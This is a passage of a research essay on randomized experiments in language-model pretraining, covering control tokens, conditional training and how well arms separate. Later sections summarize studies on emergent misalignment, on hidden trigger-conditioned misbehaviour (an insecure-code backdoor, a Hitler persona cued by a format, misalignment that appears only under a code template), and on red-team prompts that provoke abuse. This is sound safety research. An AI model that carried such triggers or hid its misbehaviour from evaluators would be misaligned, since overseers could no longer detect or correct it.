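Ostapenko and colleagues suggest that the rephrased text was less varied, so adding more of it helped less. They used only one seed for each source, so the exact crossing point is uncertain. Their remedy is to test each source at several lengths and fit a curve.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first tested data sources on 5 to 10 billion tokens, then put the ones that did well into full 100-billion-token midtraining runs, over five rounds. The longer runs also showed how the sources performed in combination.

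These comparisons are between short and long final phases, so they don't show what a source would do if the model trained on it from the beginning. This limitation hardly matters to a developer choosing data for the final phase, because the test closely resembles the intended use, but it is serious for someone who wants to know how the source affects a model in general.

A treatment's effect also depends on what the model can already do. Final-phase training on the practice problems of two mathematics benchmarks raised the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model's scores by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the improvement was negligible for the 405-billion-weight model. Meta believes the larger model was already good enough at reasoning not to need the practice problems.

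### Switching a treatment on and off

Altering one late segment provides only one treated unit. An experimenter could instead divide the run into many segments and randomly choose which ones receive the treatment. After each segment, they would measure a property of the whole model, such as a bias score, then compare the results for treated and untreated segments, with no need for a second branch. The model improves over time, but early and late segments have the same chance of treatment, so the trend doesn't favour either group on average.

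The main difficulty is carry-over, a form of interference in which treating one segment affects the outcomes of later ones. Let Wₜ = 1 if segment t receives the treatment and 0 if not. A simple model of the outcome is

Yₜ = trendₜ + bWₜ + c₁Wₜ₋₁ + c₂Wₜ₋₂,

where b is the immediate effect and c₁ and c₂ are what remains of it one and two segments later. Suppose b = 10 points, c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 2. These invented numbers fade at roughly the rate that Banaei and colleagues measured, if each segment lasts about 6,000 steps. The next table leaves out the trend and shows what happens if the treatment simply alternates.

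| Segment | Treatment | Immediate effect | Carry-over | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | off | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | on | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | off | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | on | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | off | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The treated segments average 11.3 and the untreated ones 4, so the estimated effect is 7.3. This estimate is too low because every untreated segment follows a treated one, whose effect partly carries over.

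Choosing three of the six segments at random gives an average estimate of 9.1. The estimate is slightly biased because treating one segment leaves fewer treatments for the others, so treated segments have slightly fewer treated predecessors than untreated ones. As the number of segments grows, this bias shrinks and the estimate approaches the immediate effect of 10. But treating every segment would raise the final score by 10 + 4 + 2 = 16. Randomization can recover b, but comparing segments still leaves out the carry-over, just as comparing documents leaves out the spillover they share.

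To also estimate the carry-over, the experimenter could compare segments with different recent histories, such as three treated segments in a row and three untreated segments in a row. With fair coin flips, each pattern has a one-in-eight chance of occurring in any stretch of three segments. A run of 20 segments has 18 such stretches, so it would contain about two of each pattern on average.

Using more segments increases the carry-over between them. If Banaei and colleagues' stage had 20 segments, each would last about 1,200 steps, and roughly two thirds of a document's effect would remain in the next one. Longer segments reduce the carry-over but leave fewer units to randomize. With six segments, there are only 20 ways to choose three, so a one-sided randomization test can't give a p-value below 0.05.

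The formula also assumes that b stays constant and that effects add up. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the effect soon after training on a document fell by about three quarters between the earliest and latest positions, so an average over segments would combine very different effects. The assumption that effects add up looks more reasonable, at least for loss, because the effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats for one copy to 0.726 for 32.

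Carry-over in a property of the whole model, such as gender bias, may also fade at a different rate from memory of particular documents. Banaei and colleagues found that predictions of held-out arXiv papers still improved by 0.042 nats compared with the control run, while inserting a paper added only another 0.023. They measured fading only in this additional gain, so their result is a poor guide to how long a change in gender bias would last.

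## Control tokens as treatment arms

Control tokens avoid carry-over between segments because both conditions run side by side throughout training. In principle, prompting with each token gives two values of a whole-model property, such as gender bias, from a single run.

CTRL, a 2019 language model, was an early example of conditional training. Its training documents began with a code for their source, so users could ask for text in the style of that source. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used control tokens to label text as desirable or undesirable, and most later work on quality and safety labels in pretraining uses a similar method.

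### Labelling text as good or bad

Korbak and colleagues divide each document into segments, which are sentences or lines of code. A scoring program gives segment xᵢ a score R(xᵢ), and a token cᵢ goes in front of the segment:

cᵢ = "good" if R(xᵢ) ≥ t, and "bad" otherwise,

where t is a threshold. Training then maximizes

log p(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ) = Σᵢ [log p(cᵢ | earlier text) + log p(xᵢ | earlier text, cᵢ)].

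The first term trains the model to predict the next label, and the second trains it to predict the segment given its label. The model trains on all the text, including the bad segments. To generate text, the user starts with the "good" token, and the software sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero so the model can't switch to it. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without a token, because unlabelled text would otherwise be unfamiliar to the model. They found that labelling each segment worked much better than labelling each document once.

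The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, meaning rude or abusive. In the second, a program counted pieces of personal information, such as names and email addresses. In the third, another program counted violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide. In the last two tasks, a single detected item made a segment "bad". In the toxicity task, a sentence counted as bad if its estimated probability of being toxic was above 0.00056, or about 1 in 1,800.

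### What the labels did to output and ability

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary training and four other methods. Their models had 124 million weights and trained on 3.32 billion tokens from either the Pile or Python files. Filtering drops documents with low average scores. Unlikelihood training makes the tokens in bad segments less probable. Reward-weighted regression gives higher-scoring segments more weight, and advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a predicted score.

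Over 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional model, about a thirteenth as high. The labels also gave some protection against hostile prompts. When another language model searched for prompts to provoke abuse, the most effective one produced an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditional one. But every method left weaknesses, and the attacks were still improving after ten rounds.

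To measure general ability, they fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table shows average scores for two of the tasks.

| Training method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

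Conditional training lowered scores on these tests little or not at all, and it slightly raised accuracy on LAMBADA. It did worse than ordinary training on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs. Only filtering matched ordinary training there, and only when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

The labels worked better when they were used from the start of training. With conditional training throughout, the model produced 0.0013 pieces of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for the best result from adding feedback only in the second half of training.

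### An arm compared with a model trained on selected text

The filtered models show how an arm inside one model compares with a separate model trained on selected text. In theory, the two should write alike. If we ignore the context around each segment, a perfect learner prompted with "good" would generate segment x with probability

p(x | good) = p(x) / P(R ≥ t) if R(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

A filter that removed every bad segment would leave text with exactly this distribution. With unlimited data and perfect learning, it wouldn't matter whether the developer had labelled the bad text or deleted it.

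The real models differed. The conditional model's output was cleaner than the filtered model's on toxicity and personal information, but less clean on code style. On personal information and code style, filtering moved the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, a much larger model that Korbak and colleagues used as a reference for general ability. This fits their view that the conditional model learns useful things from bad text without imitating it. If they are right, the "good" arm of an experiment benefits from text that a filtered model never had.

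The comparison doesn't cleanly test arms against separate models, because the filter removed whole documents and used a different toxicity threshold, and the remaining documents were repeated to reach the same number of tokens. The models were also very small. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. For the largest model, removing individual medical tokens raised the loss on medical text to what an unfiltered model would reach with about a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents raised it only to what an unfiltered model would reach with about a 30th. If toxic text behaves similarly, a large filtered model would differ from a "good" arm more than the small ones did.

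Removing unsafe text from the training data can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights and measured how often harmful requests succeeded after further training on mathematics problems. Using only the safest part of the pretraining data raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. They suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

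### The contrast between labels from a scorer

Suppose we prompt a conditional model with "good" and then with "bad", and subtract one toxicity score from the other. The difference does not measure the effect of training on toxic text, because the scorer assigned the labels based on the text, just as the perfect doctor chose patients by foreseeing their responses. "Bad" sentences probably come more often from forums and "good" ones from reference works, so the labels also reflect differences in topic, length and style. The two scores would differ even though nobody had changed any of the text.

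Such a contrast can be large when the labels identify a document's source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web domain before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, their model with 1.6 billion weights scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. It scored 54.7% with no address.

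The same weights gave both scores, so the 7.3-point gap shows that the model behaves differently under the two labels. It doesn't measure how training on 4chan affects a model's accuracy. The model may have learned that correct answers are more common on trivia sites, and under the 4chan label it predicts what a 4chan user would write.

### Quality and safety labels since 2025

Recent studies have used labels with much larger models, but a scorer or the document's source still determines each label. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate documents on a five-step scale and put each rating before the document's text. A model with 7.5 billion weights, trained from scratch with labels only on its mathematics and code documents, averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, against 43.1 for an ordinary model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,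 it scored 50.2, against 35.8 for the ordinary model.

Cui and colleagues also tried the quality labels in the ordinary model's prompts, so the wording of the prompt alone can't explain the gain. In a related test that continued training from an early checkpoint, the labelled model did about as well as the ordinary one without a label in the prompt. This suggests that most of the improvement is specific to the "high" arm rather than general to the model.

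Some of the benefit reached untreated material. In another run from the early checkpoint, only 15% of a general mixture was labelled, all of it mathematics and code, yet the MMLU score rose from 48.9 to 50.8. Results were more mixed late in training. For a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens, labelling code raised the HumanEval score by 10.3 points compared with ordinary training on the same code, but lowered the score on another programming test by 4.7 points.

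Other experiments found much smaller gains. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The average benchmark score was 46.7 with ordinary training and 46.6 with quality labels, rising to 47.0 when the prompt included the top label. The data had already passed a quality filter, which left only three quality levels to label. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used scores at least ten times finer in the same setting and reached 47.3, averaged over three seeds. The narrow range of quality may explain the difference from Cui and colleagues, whose largest gains were in mathematics and code, but neither study isolates the reason.

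To make a model safer, Maini and colleagues scattered a marker through harmful passages, then used the same kind of search as Sam and colleagues to steer the model away from the marker. Changes to the data alone, such as adding refusals and moral lessons, had reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 20.0%. Adding the markers reduced it to about 8%. The rate was about 30% for a model that had standard pretraining and met the markers only in fine-tuning, but that model apparently lacked the other safety data too, so the difference can't be attributed to the timing of the markers alone.

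Labels are also practical at large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model pretrained on text labeled with readable strings for type, language, domain and source. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the developers stopped training the model to predict these strings but kept them in front of the text.

### Assigning the labels by coin flip

To turn conditional training into a randomized experiment, the experimenter chooses the labels without looking at the text.

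1. Flip a coin for each document in the pool to give it label A or B.
2. Apply the treatment, such as swapping pronouns, only to the documents labelled B.
3. Put the labels in front of the text and train one model on everything.
4. Give the model the same test prompts under A and under B, and subtract the A result from the B result.

Without step 2, each label would have probability one half for every text x, so p(x | A) = p(x | B) = p(x), and a perfect learner would behave identically under the two labels. Any systematic difference after step 2 must therefore come from the treatment. This is not guaranteed when a scorer assigns the labels.

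Some details of Korbak and colleagues' method need to change. Each document should get a single coin flip, with the resulting label repeated before every sentence, because flipping separately for each sentence would put treated sentences in the context of untreated ones. The model should also not be trained to predict the labels. The first label in a document is random, so the model can't learn to predict it, and Gao and colleagues found that training on the label text slightly hurt performance even when the labels were informative.

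An alternative is to put every document in both arms, with the original under A and the treated version under B. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) does something similar in fine-tuning, pairing each prompt with three kinds of response, each under its own random string. Matching the documents this way removes chance differences between the arms. But the model then trains on two near-copies of every document, so what it learns from the treated version can easily affect its behaviour under A.

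### When the contrast equals the effect of a control run

Let Y_B(a, b) be the outcome under label B, where a = 1 if the documents labelled A receive the treatment and b = 1 if those labelled B do. Define Y_A(a, b) in the same way. The run reveals Y_B(0, 1) − Y_A(0, 1), whereas a comparison with a control run would give Y_B(1, 1) − Y_B(0, 0). If the labels are interchangeable before treatment, so that Y_A(0, 0) = Y_B(0, 0), then

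contrast = total effect − [Y_B(1, 1) − Y_B(0, 1)] − [Y_A(0, 1) − Y_A(0, 0)].

The first bracket is how much behaviour under B would change if the A documents were treated too, and the second is how much the treated B documents have shifted behaviour under A. Both are spillovers between the arms. Suppose a bias score would be 0.70 with no documents treated and 0.50 with all of them treated. If the run gives 0.66 under A and 0.56 under B, the contrast is −0.10, half the total effect of −0.20. Randomization does not make the brackets zero, and their size depends on how well the model separates the arms.

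Interchangeable labels are easier to arrange. Ordinary words are unsuitable because they already mean something to the model. Gao and colleagues raised scores on a quiz benchmark with an invented web address that contained the words "fact quiz master". Meaningless labels can work as well as real ones, since replacing each domain with a random string left the average benchmark score unchanged at 56.7. Even random strings may differ slightly by chance, but an experimenter can measure this by splitting the untreated documents between two labels and comparing them. If four of eight labels are chosen at random for treatment, there are 70 possible assignments, as in the earlier test on eight documents, and the same randomization test applies.

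The model also has to use the label. A random label carries no information about an untreated text, so it helps prediction only where the treatment has changed the text. If the change is rare or subtle, the model may largely ignore the label, and the contrast will be close to zero even if the treatment has a real effect on the whole model. As a check, the loss on treated text that the model hasn't trained on should be lower under B than under A. If it isn't, a null result on other tests is only weak evidence that the treatment has no effect.

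A label can also change how much the model learns from the text after it, although this design assumes that it doesn't. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found this effect in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements that linked made-up aliases to famous people. Statements that followed one random string agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the data, while statements that followed another contradicted them. They then trained the model on new statements, all correct, with some following each string. Over 20 seeds, each with new strings and a new random split of the people, the model learned more from the new statements that followed the previously reliable string.

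The difference was small and came from fine-tuning, but the effect was stronger in larger models. If a treatment inserts false claims under B, the model might learn less from everything under B, including the parts the experimenter did not change. The contrast would then combine the effect of the false claims with the effect of this reduced learning. To check for this, an experimenter could add new, true facts under each label and test whether the model recalls them equally well.

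The labelled model also has to resemble an ordinary one. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained a model with empty markers to test the effect of the markers themselves, and it had the same average score as the standard model, 46.7. Prompts without a label are riskier. When Gao and colleagues labelled every document to the end of training, the average score on unlabelled prompts was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi report that *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels in training can hurt performance on short prompts. It is therefore safer to keep a label in every test prompt and to leave the treatment out of any unlabelled documents.

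Finally, each label covers only half the pool. If the model kept what it learned under A entirely separate from what it learned under B, each arm would behave like a model trained on half the data, with weaker grammar and fewer facts. The experimenter wants the arms to differ only in what the treatment changes and to share everything else. Ordinary training favours this on text like the training documents, because the model predicts better if it shares what the two halves have in common and uses the label where they differ. But low training loss doesn't determine how the model behaves on prompts unlike anything in the pool, such as a test of some general disposition, and there the treatment's effect may appear in both arms or in neither.

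## Whether a control token keeps two arms apart

A two-token run can fail in two opposite ways. In leakage, the treated documents also change the model's behaviour under the untreated token, which shrinks the difference between the two arms. In cue learning, the model associates the treated behaviour with the token itself, and shows more or less of it than a model trained without tokens would.

Suppose the treatment rewrites documents so that the assistants in them flatter their users, and the outcome is the share of the model's answers that contain flattery. Without tokens, a run with no documents rewritten would give 10% and a separate run with all of them rewritten would give 40%, a total effect of 30 points. The table shows what a single run with tokens A (untreated) and B (treated) might give. All the numbers are invented.

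| | Under A | Under B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect separation | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| Leakage | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Cue learning, too much | 10% | 60% | 50 |
| Cue learning, too little | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| Leakage and cue learning | 20% | 50% | 30 |

Let ℓ be the result under A minus that of the untreated run, and c the result under B minus that of the treated run. The contrast is then too large by c − ℓ. In the last row the two errors cancel, so the contrast is right although the results under A and B are both off. The experimenter can't tell which row applies from the results under A and B, which are the only ones available. Part of c may also come from the single run treating only half the documents, rather than from the token.

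### Labels that protect stored knowledge

A token can change how much a model learns from the text around it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits of biographical fact each model stored per weight. In some runs, only an eighth of the tokens described the people of interest. The rest came from "junk" biographies of people drawn from a population of 100 million, so the same person rarely appeared twice.

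The next table compares these runs with a junk-free run in which each person of interest appeared 100 times.

| Training data | Appearances per person | Knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| Junk, no token | 100 | As little as 1/20 |
| Junk, no token | 300 | About 1/3 |
| Junk, no token | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| Junk, token on the useful biographies | 100 | About 1/2 |
| Junk, token on the useful biographies | 300 | The same |

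Repeated junk about the same thousand people did no harm, so the damage seems to come from the number of new facts in the junk rather than the junk's share of the data. Putting a unique token on the junk instead of the useful text also worked.

This is good news for a developer, but an experimenter who used a labelled run to measure the harm from junk would underestimate it, because the token blocks spillover that is part of the total effect. At 100 appearances, the model loses up to 95% of its useful knowledge to junk in ordinary training and about half with the token. The distortion would probably be smaller with real web pages, which are less extreme than random biographies.

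### Random strings as signs of reliability

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their model learned more from new statements when those statements followed a string that had previously marked reliable ones. They also varied how accurately the strings marked reliability. When the strings were right half the time, and so carried no information, the model treated statements after either string alike. When they were right 95% of the time, the model learned false statements after the "reliable" string better than true statements after the "unreliable" one.

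The training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of statement, but a difference appeared when the model had to use the statements to answer questions. The earlier check, which compares the loss on treated text under each token, can therefore miss this kind of cue learning.

### Prompts with no token

Most people who use a model won't put an experimenter's token in their prompts, so its performance without one matters. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on labelled documents did worse when the prompt had no label, but the size of the drop varied widely across tests. Accuracy was 72.4% on ARC-Easy, against 75.1% for ordinary training, but 28.8% against 42.7% on ARC-Challenge. Leaving a tenth of the documents unlabelled throughout training raised the average to 56.4, slightly above the ordinary model's 55.7.

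Unlabelled documents don't always prevent the problem. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* tested models on artificial languages, where the right answer is known exactly. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, define a language, which gives 32 possible grammars. A label before each sentence revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices, but the experimenters hid it in half of the training sentences. They gave the models the start of a sentence without a label and counted how often the completion was grammatical.

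| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

A model that usually gets the grammar from a label apparently doesn't learn to work it out from a few words. For the models with three or five choices revealed, attempts to read the grammar from internal activations did no better than chance after five tokens. The average loss on unlabelled sentences was about the same for all the models, so anyone who looked only at loss would miss this failure too.

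A coin-flip token reveals only whether the experimenter treated a document. In that respect it resembles the label that revealed a single choice, which did no visible harm on prompts of five tokens or more. If the treatment changed a document's topic, style and vocabulary together, the token would be much more informative, and short test prompts that omit the token would be riskier.

The model can also fail to use a label when another is present. Fan and colleagues put both a web address and a fine-grained quality score before each document. The model learned faster at first but ended up about as good as one trained without labels, and it didn't seem to use either label consistently. A model might likewise fail to use an experimenter's token if the developer already labels documents by source, though nobody has tested this.

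### Instructions that absorb an unwanted trait

The most direct evidence on separation comes from fine-tuning. In 2025, two groups introduced inoculation prompting, in papers that share that name. The developer adds an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. If the method works, the model shows the trait only when the instruction is present.

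In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to a two-arm design. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, half in Spanish and half in French. When the training data carried no instruction, the model later answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish half carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model never answered in Spanish unless the prompt included that instruction.

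The two traits separated less cleanly when both occurred in every answer. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalized Spanish, with the same instruction. Without the instruction, the model answered in English, as intended, but also used capitals less than it would have otherwise. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned the capitals fully.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works because it makes the trait unsurprising. If the instruction already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, training on Spanish answers does little to change its general behavior. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found supporting evidence in four other settings. Instructions that brought out the trait more strongly before training were also better at keeping it from appearing without them after training.

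This explanation is a problem for control tokens, which are meaningless by design. Tan and colleagues tested a meaningless string on models trained to write insecure code. Such training often causes "emergent misalignment", in which the model also misbehaves in conversations unrelated to code. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented this misbehavior, but the meaningless string did not, and neither did a harmless instruction worded much like a successful one.

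In that test, however, every training example carried the string, so the string didn't distinguish any examples from others. In another of their experiments, 6,000 examples of insecure code carried a meaningless trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code did not. The model then misbehaved when the trigger was present and behaved well when it was absent. A coin-flip design is like the second experiment, because the untreated documents show the model what to do under the other token. The contrast between the two halves probably explains the different results, but the experiments also differed in their data.

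A meaningless name can also acquire a meaning beforehand. After Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B that "Bob" speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" kept Spanish from spreading about as well as an explicit instruction did. They linked "Alice" to capital letters in the same way, but "You are Alice" worked less well.

### When any fixed text has the same effect

The content of the instruction may have little to do with why an unwanted trait weakens. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated and extended seven inoculation experiments. They also trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", and tested the models without those prompts.

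Irrelevant prompts suppressed at least some traits in five of the seven experiments. In the experiment with capitalized Spanish, they made the traits appear more widely, and one experiment was inconclusive. Training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization, meaning that the model learns everything in the data partly as a response to whatever text always accompanies it. They estimate that it explains some of the benefit of inoculation but can't tell how much. They used only one seed for each result.

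This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that a meaningless string had no effect. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and different prompts, and even in their insecure-code experiment only one irrelevant prompt clearly reduced misalignment. The safest reading is that training sometimes ties behaviour to a fixed string and sometimes doesn't, so an experimenter has to test the particular string.

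To weaken the tie, Riché and Warncke replaced the single inoculation instruction with thousands of rewordings. In one set of experiments, this restored the wanted trait, such as speaking French, and brought back only a little of the unwanted one. In most of the others, the unwanted trait returned as well. Compared with a single fixed token, varied control tokens would therefore reduce cue learning but risk more leakage between the arms.

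Riché and Warncke also point out that when an instruction asks for exactly what the training data show, the loss can barely fall and the model learns nothing. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inoculation Adapters* that setting the learning rate to zero would also prevent emergent misalignment, so they train on two traits that both generalize and test whether the model keeps one and loses the other.

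Their alternative to the instruction is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that has already learned the unwanted trait. They attach it during training and remove it afterwards. Across nine experiments, the simplest version suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting did but also kept less of the wanted one, though the confidence intervals were wide. An adapter can handle behaviour that no prompt would produce, such as writing in a cipher the model has never seen, so it might work when a token fails to separate the arms.

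### Prompts that resemble the token

A behaviour that a model has tied to one piece of text may also appear after similar text. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. When the researchers asked for that format and then asked the model its name, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time.

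They trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. If these two conditions were the arms of an experiment, the difference between them would be about three times the 31% rate produced by training without the instruction. Some of the excess may come from what the instruction asks for, a problem that a meaningless token would avoid.

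"When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back 90% of the time in some models and never in others. Instructions with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought it back too. With a different inoculation instruction, only near-copies of that instruction had this effect. These differences between seeds and wordings make it hard to predict what a model will do with a token that was not in its training data.

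A new token isn't a neutral baseline either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on some correct statements that followed a third, unfamiliar string. When they asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did better on aliases from these statements than on aliases from statements that followed the string it had learned to treat as reliable. They could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two training stages into one.

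Unintended prompts triggered misaligned replies less often when the model had written its own training text. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, with an instruction to give wrong answers. With that exact instruction, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned replies to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned replies under similar or opposite instructions. Pretraining documents come from other writers, so they are more like the answers written by another model.

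### When the documents themselves act as tokens

Treated documents often share features other than their token. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and used no special token. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answer inside a code template. Even with 90% insecure code, the model looked almost perfectly well behaved unless the prompt included the template.

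An untreated arm could look unaffected for the same reason. If the test questions don't resemble the treated documents, the model may show no trace of the treatment under A, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the token had kept the arms apart. The test should therefore include questions that resemble the treated documents, asked under both tokens.

### After further training

Developers nearly always train a model further after pretraining, which could erase a control token's meaning. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the meaning survived training on 16 billion unlabelled tokens at the end of the run. Putting a suitable invented web address in the prompt still raised the model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, while an ordinary model's score rose from 55.7 to 55.8. The gain is small, but the larger differences that Gao and colleagues found between addresses also came from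 this model.

Later training can also shrink a contrast without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers almost vanished under ordinary prompts. They were about ten times as common with the code template, but still only 0.41% of answers. The difference in percentage points was therefore almost zero, but the ratio shows that the model still distinguished the two conditions. An experimenter should measure both arms before and after post-training.

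### Checks on separation

One check is to leave a random tenth of the documents with no token and no treatment. If the model behaves differently with no token than under A, the tokens have changed its behaviour, and the contrast may not apply to ordinary prompts. If the two match, the check is less informative, because leakage could have moved both results by the same amount. The token should be left out entirely, with no empty placeholder, because Riché and Warncke warn that the markers around an empty system prompt can act as a cue.

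The earlier check, which splits the untreated documents between two tokens, A₁ and A₂, can also split the treated documents between B₁ and B₂. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with uninformative strings is a version of this check, and the model passed it.

The experimenter can use the same run to measure how much facts leak between tokens. They write a set of invented facts, randomly add half of them to documents under B₁, and hold out the rest. Suppose the model later recalls 60% of the included facts under B₁ and 20% under A₁, and gets 5% of the held-out facts right under either token. Inclusion then has an effect of 55 points under B₁ and 15 under A₁, so about 27% of the effect has leaked to A₁. If recall is better under B₂ than under A₁, the model has probably grouped the tokens by treatment. A general disposition may leak more or less than facts do, so the experimenter can't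 simply use the 27% to correct a bias score.

Only separate runs measure ℓ and c directly, and small models make them affordable. The experimenter trains one small model with control tokens and two without them, one of those two on untreated documents and the other on treated documents. The 1.7-billion-weight model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* took 790 GPU-hours, so three models of that size would take 2,370 GPU-hours, or about $4,100 at $1.75 an hour. Repeating the runs with new seeds would be worth the money, given how much the Hitler models differed from one another.

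The small models should be large enough to learn the cue. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their main experiment across the Pythia family, the tendency to learn more after the reliable string became noticeable only at about one billion weights. A comparison between 100-million-weight models would probably have found no cue learning.

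## What one run says about other runs

Suppose an experimenter randomly chooses 10,000 of 20,000 documents to include in a run and finds that inclusion lowers a document's loss by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.007. The standard error measures the uncertainty from randomly choosing documents within that run. A second run, with new initial weights and a new data order, might still give 0.06 or 0.14.

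### One model or the training procedure

Lesci and colleagues define memorization as an effect in one particular model. Older methods train many models with and without a text and average the differences. Lesci and colleagues call that average architectural memorization:

architectural memorization = E_ψ[τ(ψ)].

Here ψ stands for whatever varies between runs, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, and τ(ψ) is the effect of the text in a run with those settings. The difference-in-differences paper describes averaging τ(ψ) over runs as a drawback, because the average describes an architecture and not the model someone wants to know about. Its method avoids the averaging by staying within one run.

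Sellam and colleagues distinguish a model "artifact", meaning one finished set of weights, from the "procedure" that produced it. They warn that many published claims about BERT rest on a single artifact.

For individual documents, the difference between the two is large. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of 16.8 million documents, so about 64 models trained on any given document. For each of those models, a membership inference attack estimated the probability that the document had been in the training data. The average estimate was 0.543, and for a typical document the estimates varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.143, so the same document could look included in one model and held out from another.

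An average over many documents can be much steadier. If the swings were independent across documents, the average over 10,000 of them would have a standard deviation of only 0.0014. But a larger sample doesn't remove a swing that many documents share.

### Where more documents stop helping

Let τ be the average effect over all the runs that a procedure could produce, and let σ_run be the standard deviation of the true effect from run to run. An experimenter carries out R runs, each with n included and n held-out documents, all new to the experiment. If the losses within each group have standard deviation s, the variance of the estimate of τ is

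σ_run²/R + 2s²/(nR).

Adding documents reduces only the second term. For the effect in one particular model, R = 1 and the second term is the whole variance. The table assumes a single run, with s = 0.5 and an invented σ_run of 0.02.

| Documents per group | Standard error for this model | Standard error for the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
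| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.020 |

The two terms are equal at 1,250 documents per group, and the last column barely changes beyond 10,000. Four runs with 2,500 documents per group would give a standard error of 0.012 for the procedure, which is lower than a single run could reach with any number of documents.

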